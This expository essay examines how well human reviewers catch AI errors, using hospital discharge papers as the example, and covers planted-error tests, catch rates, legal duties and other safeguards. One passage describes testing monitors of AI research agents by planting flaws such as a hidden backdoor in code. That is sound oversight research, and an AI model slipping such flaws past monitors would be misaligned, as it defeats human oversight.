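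Treating her judgements as correct by definition is reasonable in a proof about computation, but it removes the main difficulty in review, which is that they may be wrong. If clinicians widely misunderstood what a genetic variant meant, a debate could follow the protocol perfectly and arrive at their mistake. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar objection, that splitting a hard question into parts often leaves some parts that are matters of judgement, on which experts disagree. They think splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but that how often this holds in alignment research is an open question.

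A 2020 experiment gives some reason to doubt that people can reliably review an argument by judging its steps separately. Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument and then combined the verdicts. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

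Zhang and colleagues' own proof allows for a reviewer who can make mistakes. She runs a series of small checks on the model's claim, rejects the claim as soon as one fails, and accepts it once enough have passed. The checks must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model answers. She can often ensure this by choosing them at random. For example, to test a claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts, she could pick one of its J requirements at random and compare it with the records. If there is a conflict, she has at least a 1 in J chance of finding it.

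More checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim but increase the risk of rejecting a true one, because each is another chance for her to slip. Suppose a false claim would fail at least 10% of the possible checks. Then 29 random checks bring the chance of accepting it below 5%, since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%, if she carries them all out correctly. But if she wrongly fails a true claim on 1% of checks, it survives all 29 only

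**0.99²⁹ = 75%**

of the time. If only one possible check in 1,000 would expose the error, she would need nearly 3,000 random checks to reach the same 5%, and it would be quicker to go through all 1,000 in order. Random checks therefore work best when an error affects many parts of the output, and they are poorly suited to a single missing allergy.

Some mathematical tasks have much better checks. To verify the product of two large tables of numbers, a reviewer can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes each test at most half the time, so five tests reduce its chance of acceptance to at most about 3%, and they take far less work than redoing the multiplication. Zhang and colleagues show that, under assumed levels of mental effort, a person could complete these five checks reliably enough even when she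 could not complete the full calculation.

Their theorem takes as given how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the reviewer carries out the check wrongly. They have not measured either rate in people, since their simulations used a second language model as the reviewer. The ward doctor could ask the model a dozen follow-up questions about the genetic result and get a plausible reply to each. Unless she knows how often such questions would expose a wrong interpretation, the replies give her no measurable reason to accept the model's interpretation.

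## Measuring what the review adds

A hospital can measure its clinicians' catch rate by planting errors in its own drafts. To learn whether the review is worth having, it must also count the correct drafts that clinicians introduce errors into, and compare the reviewed drafts with what the model or the clinicians would have produced alone.

### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airport security has worked this way for more than 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US aviation authority's plan to add images of guns and other threats to X-rays of passengers' bags and record how screeners responded. In the current version, a screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the computer immediately shows whether it added the image. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the image; otherwise, someone searches the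 bag.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who spotted more of the images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than for the planted images. In a hospital, planted errors would probably also be more useful for tracking whether review is improving than for measuring the exact share of real errors it catches.

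Medicine already has a similar practice. US clinical laboratories must process, along with real patients' samples, some samples whose results are known but undisclosed (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

### Making planted errors resemble real ones

Planted errors overstate the catch rate if they are easier to spot than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images with planted threats and judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no attacker would put it, as when a gun lay on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images where the software had added a threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those where it had added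 one to a bag.

In a discharge paper, the equivalent would be a dose no doctor would prescribe, or a sentence that doesn't sound like the model. A wrong dose in the drug list would also look odd if the correct one still appeared in the text below. The hospital could have the model rewrite the affected passages to match the wrong fact, then check whether a clinician outside the test can pick out the altered drafts.

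People who invent errors tend to make them too easy to find. When Litvak first planted errors in psychology papers, the AI systems found them so readily that the test was useless. He made harder errors partly by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The hospital should also plant omissions, because they are common in AI-written notes and hard to notice.

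The best source of planted errors is the model's own mistakes, but the hospital shouldn't take them only from its clinicians' corrections. Somebody has already caught those errors, so a test built from them would overestimate the catch rate. The hospital should also include errors from incident reports and from the random sample of unflagged papers, ideally after senior clinicians have compared each one with the full record.

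The collection also needs renewing. Screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied detected a rising share of the planted images over the four years. They may have improved, or come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

### Keeping the test blind and the patients safe

Clinicians should know that the hospital plants errors in some drafts, but not which ones. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A single announced test week would increase the overstatement. If the hospital plants errors continuously, any extra care this produces becomes part of the normal review, so the measured detection rate is closer to the true one.

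The number of planted errors can also affect how alert clinicians are. Planting 60 in 10,000 drafts would raise the share of drafts with an error from 3% to about 3.6%, which is unlikely to make clinicians noticeably more alert. Planting 300 would nearly double the share. Airports accept a large increase partly because frequent targets help screeners stay attentive. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study planted images in 2.9% of X-rays. A hospital could do the same, but its measured catch rate would then apply only while the planting continued.

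The main ethical limit is that no planted error may affect a patient's care. The altered draft should exist only on the reviewer's screen, where no nurse or pharmacist can act on it. After the clinician signs, the software should remove the planted error, show her the original passage and ask her to confirm it. If any of these steps fails, the software should not release the paper. The original draft also needs a proper review, since about two of the 60 will contain an error the model made itself. The hospital should not run a test while a clinician is going through the paper with the patient, because she might read out the wrong dose.

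Invented patients avoid most of these risks, but a doctor who knows everyone on her ward will recognise them as a test. They suit reviewers who sign papers for patients they have never met.

Using the results to discipline individuals would be unfair and counterproductive. Buser and colleagues found that separating stronger screeners from weaker ones with the minimum acceptable reliability took about 100 planted images per screener. The recommended standard for results that could affect someone's job was higher, at 159 to 324 images depending on the period. If the hospital's 60 errors went to 20 clinicians, each would see only three. Clinicians who feared punishment would also have a reason to change anything that looked slightly unusual, and so spoil more correct drafts.

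### What 42 out of 60 can show

Suppose the clinicians correct 42 of the 60 planted errors, a catch rate of 70%. With so few errors, luck could have moved the result considerably, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 80%. For the model's 300 real errors, that means between 60 and 129 wrong papers would go out. Halving the interval would take four times as many planted errors, or about 240.

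The interval allows for chance but not for a badly chosen set of errors. Suppose 50 of the 60 were easy to notice, the kind that clinicians catch 80% of the time, and only ten were the harder kind that they catch 25% of the time. The clinicians would be expected to correct

**50 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.25 = 42.5**

errors, or about 42. But two thirds of the model's real errors are of the harder kind, so the true catch rate is 43%, well outside the interval. Planting more errors in the same proportions would make the hospital more certain of the wrong answer. It should instead plant enough of each kind to measure separate catch rates, then weight them by how often the model makes each kind of error.

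### Estimating the errors that nobody planted

The hospital can also estimate how many real errors a batch of papers contains without planting any. Two reviewers read the same papers without seeing each other's corrections. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second reviewer has found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If she found 60% of all the errors, the total is

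**24 / 0.60 = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40**

Together they found 36 different errors, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and count how many marked fish are in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first reviewer found it. This is rarely true, because some errors are easier for everyone to find. If the papers also contained 20 errors that neither reviewer could see, the reviewers would report the same numbers and the estimate would still be 40, although the true total would be 60.

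Errors that are merely hard to catch can also cause this problem. Suppose two clinicians each read all 10,000 of the hospital's papers, and each catches 80% of the 100 easier errors and 25% of the other 200. Each would find 130 errors, and both would find about 76 of the same ones. The estimate would be about 221 errors instead of 300. The hospital would think the pair had missed 37 errors, when they had missed 116.

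The estimate is also too low if the second reviewer can see what the first has changed. It can be too high if the reviewers divide the work, for example if one concentrates on drugs and the other on follow-up, because they will then find few of the same errors. The result for two similar reviewers is therefore best treated as a minimum. Using two AI reviewers would not solve the problem either, since they can miss the same kinds of errors, as Litvak's AI systems did with omissions.

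### Why edits are a poor measure of safety

Many systems record how often reviewers change the model's output, so edits are a convenient measure of review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing how often people override a machine with the machine's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a model that makes errors is not really reviewing its output.

That comparison can show that a review does nothing, but not that it works. Clinicians might change 3% of the drafts when 3% contain an error, yet change none of the drafts with errors. Reviewers can also edit often and still leave real errors in place, as happened in the paediatric discharge trial.

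To learn what the edits achieved, the hospital has to save each unedited draft and compare it with the signed paper. Assessors with access to the full record should judge both versions without knowing which is which. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the draft was correct and whether the signed paper was. The table shows the results for 10,000 papers in two cases. In both, clinicians introduce errors into 1% of the correct drafts.

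| | Error rate 3%, catch rate 43% | Error rate 1%, catch rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 300 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 129 | 30 |
| Correct drafts spoiled | 97 | 99 |
| Wrong papers after review | 268 | 169 |

In the first case, the clinicians correct about 130 papers and spoil 97, so the review reduces the number of wrong papers by only 32. In the second, the model has improved and the clinicians have become less alert. They correct 30 papers and spoil 99, so the patients would have been better off with the unreviewed drafts.

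Review reduces the number of wrong papers only when

**ec > (1 − e)h**

If a model's error rate is 3% and clinicians wrongly override 1% of its correct outputs, they must catch more than 32% of its errors for review to reduce the total number of errors. If the model's error rate is 1%, they must catch more than 99%. As models improve, even rare wrong overrides can cancel out the benefit of review. Clinicians who check the chart before changing anything should wrongly override well under 1% of correct outputs, but the hospital needs to measure this rate. It should also record how serious each error is, because correcting one tenfold overdose may be worth more than avoiding several unnecessary blood tests.

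If the software lists every paper with a changed drug, dose or follow-up instruction, assessors can measure the net benefit from those papers alone, because corrections and wrong overrides occur only where somebody made a change. In the first case, they would find 226 papers that had gone from wrong to right or from right to wrong, plus some changes that made no difference. They would still need to read a sample of unchanged papers to find out how many errors the clinicians had missed.

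Some errors become apparent only later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record, for a random selection of AI-generated work, whether a person reviewed it, what defects were found, how severe they were and how long they took to find. A hospital could do the same with errors that family doctors report. These records arrive late and miss any error that nobody traces to a signed paper, so they can supplement the comparison of drafts with signed papers but can't replace it.

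### Comparing the review with the model and the person alone

The hospital can also use the saved drafts to measure how the model would have performed alone, without giving any patient an unreviewed paper. Measuring how clinicians perform alone requires some papers written without the model. If clinicians already write one paper in twenty from scratch to keep up their skills, the hospital can choose those patients at random and use their papers for the comparison. Five hundred papers would give only a rough estimate. If 15 contained a consequential error, the rate would be 3%, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 4.9%.

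Few experiments include all three comparisons. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 that did, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured the differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' average scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

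The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better on their own. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with the same experimental design.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
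| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for overruling the AI, and their attempts to do so reduced accuracy.

The person had the final say in over 95% of the systems studied, so the evidence applies directly to review. But the AI in these two tasks was wrong 27% of the time, and many of the participants were not professionals. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average doesn't show what will happen in a particular hospital. The standard is also slightly too demanding, because when a person and an AI perform about equally, picking the higher scorer tends to pick the luckier one.

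The pattern has persisted with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all more recent. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some of the data may be wrong. A bigger limitation is that only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. The other 91% can show that AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone.

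The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. It compared experiments that differed in other ways too, but the finding fits the suggestion that a model should fill in the drugs and test results while the treating doctor explains what went wrong.

### When the model is far ahead

A diagnostic study from October 2026 found that an AI system was far more accurate than doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results for the system, MAI-DxO, in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. Park (2026) gives the main figures in a report for the Korean news site iNews24. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 22% for generalist physicians working from memory and 36% for those who could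 use textbooks and the internet. On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

These figures compare the system with physicians working without it, so they don't measure how well a physician would do when reviewing its diagnoses. If the pattern in the two meta-analyses holds, a generalist who overruled the system on her own judgement would probably make the diagnoses in such cases less accurate. She could still help by supplying evidence the system lacks, such as what she noticed when she examined the patient.

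The comparison also favours the AI in one respect. Park notes the objection that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard, so the study doesn't show that the system beats the best available human diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the study was also a simulation and did not measure what happened to patients, though Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

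### Cases where people with AI did better

MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, is among the best evidence that people and AI can work well together in routine care. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists in that group found about 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms barely changed. The trial shows that AI improved the radiologists' work, but it had no group in which the AI decided alone, so we can't tell from it how much the radiologists added.

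In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out complete social-science studies, from choosing a question to writing up the results. In half of the 200 main runs, the agents worked without interruption. In the other half, a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. Expert assessors found critical failures in 72% of the uninterrupted runs and 16% of the runs with human checks.

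Human review alone can't account for this difference, because the runs with human checks also used fixed code to prepare the data and calculate the results, while the uninterrupted agents wrote their own code for both. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two changes in 80 more runs, and the results suggested that each helped independently.

The 16% also makes the reviewed studies look sounder than they were. In 35% of them, the method still did not meet the standard for a credible claim about cause and effect, compared with 69% without the checks. The improvement is large by either measure, but the experiment had no group of researchers working without AI, so it can't show whether the reviewed system matched them.

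### Reporting reliability with the reviewers included

A buyer can't work out from a model's accuracy alone how much review it will need. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the model and its reviewers as one system. An organisation sets a reliability target and chooses a kind of rule for sending cases to a person, such as sending any case where the model's stated confidence falls below a threshold. It uses one set of cases to find the cheapest rule that meets the target, then tests that rule on different cases.

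The test used 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%, most likely because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. Choosing GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would mean 960 more reviews per 10,000 cases.

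The calculation requires an assumption about how well the reviewers perform. A hospital that assumed perfect reviewers would overestimate the reliability of the whole system, so it should use its own measured catch rate and wrong override rate.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for companies whose AI agents carry out AI research. The company would plant flaws, such as a code change that creates a hidden way in, and report the share that got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Testing only the reviewers would miss most of the problem, because they see so little of the work and can't catch flaws that never reach them. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50 of them after further AI filtering.

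Outside testers have planted flaws to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people behind those monitors. They also suggest giving senior staff deliberately flawed proposals, such as one to release a model, and reporting how many the staff reject. Such a test would need safeguards to keep staff from acting on a planted proposal, just as a test with a planted dose would need them to keep the dose from reaching a patient.

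### Checking whether people understand what they approve

When nobody knows the right answer, a company can't easily plant a realistic error, but it can test whether the people responsible understand the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment and its conclusions, and question the people who directed it. The session would resemble an oral thesis defence, and the researchers could not use AI to answer.

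Between them, the researchers would need to understand thoroughly how the work was designed, what the code does and how they carried it out, and to know the findings well. They would not have to explain the internal causes of a model's behavior, since often nobody can. If they failed, they would have to stop that work and any release that depended on it until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything.

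Bodkin and colleagues support the proposal with data from leading open-source AI projects, where the amount of code has grown and the number of human review comments per line has fallen. This is concerning, but comments have the same weakness as edits, since a reviewer may read code carefully and have nothing to say, or comment on its style and miss a serious flaw.

The audits would measure one thing a reviewer needs to catch errors, but not the share of errors she catches. The hospital could try a small version by asking a clinician, soon after she signs a document, why the patient stopped taking a particular drug. If she doesn't know, she probably didn't check whether the draft was right about it. But a clinician who explains every line correctly may still have missed the allergy the draft left out.

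## Legal duties and other safeguards

The hospital may know from planted errors that its clinicians catch 43% of the model's mistakes, but the main European and American rules set no minimum rate. The rules mostly concern whether a person has the information, time and authority to overrule a system, and a reviewer with all three can still miss most of the errors.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, and some medical devices. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions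 by name.

A supplier could probably satisfy most of this on paper by providing documentation, training material about automation bias and a way to reject a draft, even if clinicians caught only 20% of the errors. Awareness of this bias may not help much, since a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not work in a trial with medical students. The best argument that such a system would break the law rests on the word "effectively" and on the Act's aim of preventing or minimising risks. If tests showed that most dangerous errors got through, a regulator could argue that nobody was overseeing the system effectively. Courts have not settled this, because the duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

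Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the way the Act divides duties between suppliers and users does not match the causes of automation bias. A supplier can explain the bias in a manual, for example, but the hospital decides how many drafts a clinician has to sign in an hour.

The Act sets stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. A second check helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If two clinicians each caught 43% of the errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 68%. If each still caught 43% overall, but 80% of the easier errors and 25% of the harder ones, together they would catch about 61%.

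*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The hospital's drafting tool might not count as a medical device, in which case Article 14 may never apply to it.

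### Human involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

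Organisations can avoid Article 22 by putting a person between the system and the decision, so courts have had to decide when that person's involvement is enough. In a case before the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023), SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness, argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. But banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low, and the court ruled that a score with such a "determining role" is itself an automated decision.

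In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in Uber's decisions to close four drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, Uber said that two members of its risk team made the final decision and had to consider facts beyond the software's findings. For three of the drivers, Uber did not explain how these employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. It treated those decisions as fully automated. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court considered the reviews "only a symbolic act". The court found real human involvement plausible in the fourth case because Uber had interviewed the driver.

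In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

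A reviewer with a low catch rate would probably satisfy these rulings if she examined the evidence and sometimes changed the result. The Amsterdam court asked whether people had influenced the decision, and someone who catches 20% of the errors does influence it. Frequent agreement with the system doesn't prove that a review is a formality, and a court that sees only a few cases would struggle to distinguish a careful reviewer of a reliable system from one who never opens the file. The World Economic Forum article on oversight argues that regulation can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but can't guarantee that she will recognize when she should.

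### US rules for clinical software

Under US law, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. One is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets this criterion. It recommends that developers identify the software's sources, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and show the clinician when expected information about a patient is missing.

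The FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions meets its criterion for clinician review, because the clinician probably won't have time to examine the basis for the advice. The National Law Review points out that many situations in healthcare could count as time-critical.

The FDA's examples of software that can qualify for the exemption include a tool that gathers medication needs and follow-up instructions to help a clinician prepare discharge papers. The hospital's model might therefore qualify if it showed its sources clearly. It would not automatically be disqualified if clinicians caught few of its errors, because the criterion concerns whether the software is meant to let them review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can do this in practice, but it sets no pass mark. This gap is serious because exempt software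 does not need FDA clearance, and the clinician may be the main safeguard left.

The rules are stricter for a rare genetic result. Software that analyses a genetic sequence to identify variants or their clinical relevance remains a medical device, even if a clinician reviews every result.

### Blame and accountability

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described the "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies the idea to Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. She was watching television, so it is hard to call her blameless, but Uber could have foreseen that someone monitoring a mostly reliable car would lose concentration. Htin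 also describes social workers who face blame for ignoring the data if they overrule an algorithm and a tragedy follows, or for enforcing the algorithm's bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that oversight rules can legitimise systems that are too flawed to use. Officials may approve a doubtful system because a person will check it, even when the evidence suggests people can't do so reliably. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that the planned oversight works before they adopt a system. The researcher Johannes Walter similarly writes in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

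Defenders of review can reply that finding errors is only one of its purposes, and that an average catch rate wouldn't measure the others. People who lose a job or a benefit may want someone to explain the decision and answer for it. They may also know something that isn't in the file, as a driver might when software mistakes an unusual route for fraud. A reviewer can listen and make an exception that the system's designers never considered.

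These are good reasons to give people someone to appeal to, but they don't justify relying on a signature to find errors. An appeal also requires the affected person to know that something has gone wrong. A driver notices at once that he can't work, but a patient whose paper leaves out a blood test doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

Accountability also works better when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Htin uses a test from US negligence law, under which someone is careless if she omits a precaution that meets this condition:

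**cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss**

Suppose the model leaves out 20 allergies in 10,000 papers and the clinicians miss 15 of them. If each miss has a 1% chance of causing a reaction that costs $150,000, the expected loss is $22,500. Software that compares every paper with the allergy list might cost $5,000, while having clinicians spend two extra minutes per paper searching the record by hand would cost about $33,000 at $100 an hour. If either method would find all the omissions, the hospital would be careless not to install the software, but the clinicians would not be careless to skip the extra search. Courts seldom have such exact figures, but the comparison shows why it can be wrong to blame the last person who signed.

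Htin would hold organisations negligent if they relied on a reviewer without designing the work around human limits. After an unexplained harm, Htin would also presume the developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. Holm and colleagues, who imagined the junior doctor with the chest-pain patient, argue for no-fault compensation, which pays injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence. That would help patients and take pressure off clinicians, but it would not by itself reduce the number of errors.

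### Limiting harm in other ways

Automatic checks against records are often the best substitute for review. The FDA guidance gives examples such as alerts about drug allergies, duplicate tests, and low potassium in a patient prescribed the heart drug digoxin. Fixed rules work the same way from the first paper to the last, however fluent the draft is.

Suppose 120 of the hospital's 200 harder errors contradict the record's lists of drugs, allergies and pending tests. Software flags 90% of these, and clinicians correct 90% of the flagged errors. If clinicians remain as careful with everything else, the number of wrong papers falls from 170 to about 100. The software works best if the model puts drugs and doses in fixed fields instead of sentences.

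The hospital can also use the model for fewer tasks. Suppose another 60 of the harder errors are faulty explanations in the papers of 500 patients with complicated illnesses, and clinicians catch only 15 of them. If the doctors who treated these patients wrote the explanations themselves and got 3% wrong, 15 faulty explanations would go out instead of 45. The total number of wrong papers would fall to about 70. At 20 minutes per explanation, the doctors would spend about 167 hours writing all 500.

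Delaying an action helps only if somebody can discover the error in the meantime. Uber could have told drivers what it suspected and waited a week for their answers before closing their accounts. Delaying a discharge paper would help much less, because the patient needs it on the way home. The hospital could instead have a pharmacist phone patients on high-risk drugs within two days. The call would come too late to prevent an allergic reaction to the first tablet, but in time to book many of the blood tests missing from the discharge paper.

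Monitoring outcomes can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for, if the hospital chooses the right outcome. Suppose 1,000 of its 10,000 patients would normally return within a month. Chance could easily move that number by 60 in either direction, so 20 extra returns caused by wrong papers would go unnoticed. A measure closer to the error is much more sensitive. If the share of patients on a certain drug who have their repeat blood test falls from 90% to 40% after the model arrives, the hospital has a clear reason to investigate. Htin also proposes that organisations report serious failures and near misses to a central database, so that a hospital that discovers a problem could warn others.

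Some procedures limit harm without anyone judging an output's content. Naito proposes one for patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit work and AI makes it cheap to produce. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. If V is the number of submissions, L the reviewer time that each needs and C the time available, careful review is possible only if

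**V × L ≤ C**

Hiring more reviewers may not help for long. If the total load grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). Naito would instead cap the load that reviewers accept, estimating that load from easily counted features such as pages, claims and citations. Submitters could exceed the cap by accepting a longer wait. In a simulation with assumed values, this postponed the overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. However, the cap would not find any errors, and it would delay good submissions as well as bad ones.

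A hospital can't turn patients away to protect its reviewers' time, and Naito doesn't propose the method for institutions that control their own caseload. But the inequality still applies. Checking 10,000 papers at 12 minutes each takes 2,000 hours, so clinicians with 1,000 hours can spend only 6 minutes on each. If the hospital limited how many papers a clinician could sign in an hour, papers would queue and managers would see the shortage of time, which they don't see when clinicians rush.

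### A proof that nobody had to read

In one mathematical case, by contrast, a computer could check the whole output. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a particular function equals zero, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take one person more than 23 years of full-time work. The communities certified the proof as correct on 21 November, after several independent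 checks. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed both this proof and a later 76,000-line version.

A computer check of this kind can't establish that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so people must check that. If someone had defined the function wrongly, so that it never equalled zero, any claim about all of its zeros would be trivially true, and the computer would accept a proof of it. People also need to check that the formal proof relies on no extra assumptions and that the checking software is sound. These tasks take far less work than reading the proof, and they don't grow with its length.

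The hospital can copy this approach only in part. It can write an exact rule that every dose in a paper must match the current chart, and clinicians can review that rule once instead of checking the doses in 10,000 papers. But nobody can write a complete rule for whether a paper explains an illness correctly or includes everything that matters. A paper that matches the chart can also be wrong because the chart is wrong, whereas a proof doesn't depend on anyone's records.

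### Choosing a safeguard

An organisation can decide where to rely on review by working through these steps:

1. List the errors that the model makes, and sort them by what it takes to see them and how much harm they could do.
2. Set a limit for each group before measuring the review, and estimate how many such errors people make without the model.
3. Automate every check that software can reliably make against a trusted source.
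4. Measure the catch rate and wrong override rate for the remaining errors, and calculate how many wrong outputs would go out. If the number is within the limit, rely on review.
5. If it is not, narrow the use, make the action reversible or improve the review, then calculate again.
6. If the number is still too high, do not use the model for that task, unless the existing way of working is worse.

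The table gives a starting point for the hospital.

| What it takes to see the error | If the harm is minor or reversible | If the harm could be serious |
|---|---|---|
| Reading with attention | One careful reading | Review, with planted errors to measure the catch rate |
| Looking in one source | Automatic comparison, or checks on a sample | Automatic comparison of every paper, with a clinician to resolve differences |
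| Searching for missing content | A short list of required items | Required items copied from the record, a check by the treating doctor, and monitoring of follow-up |
| Redoing the work | Review by the treating doctor | The treating doctor writes that part |
| Knowledge the reviewer lacks | Use only with monitoring of outcomes | A qualified specialist decides, or the hospital does not use the model |

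Suppose the hospital can tolerate 80 wrong papers in 10,000. Review alone would let through 170. Adding the record check and having doctors write the 500 difficult explanations would reduce that to about 70, provided that clinicians introduce errors into very few correct drafts.

If the limit were 50, the hospital would still need to consider what would happen without the model. Clinicians who wrote every paper themselves and made a consequential error in 3% of them would send out 300 wrong papers, so abandoning the model would harm more patients than using it with these safeguards. The hospital should then keep the model and look for further improvements. Whatever the total, it should still exclude the rare genetic results, because no one on the ward can check them. A geneticist should write that part of the paper. If none is available, the ward doctor should leave out the interpretation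 and refer the patient to a geneticist.
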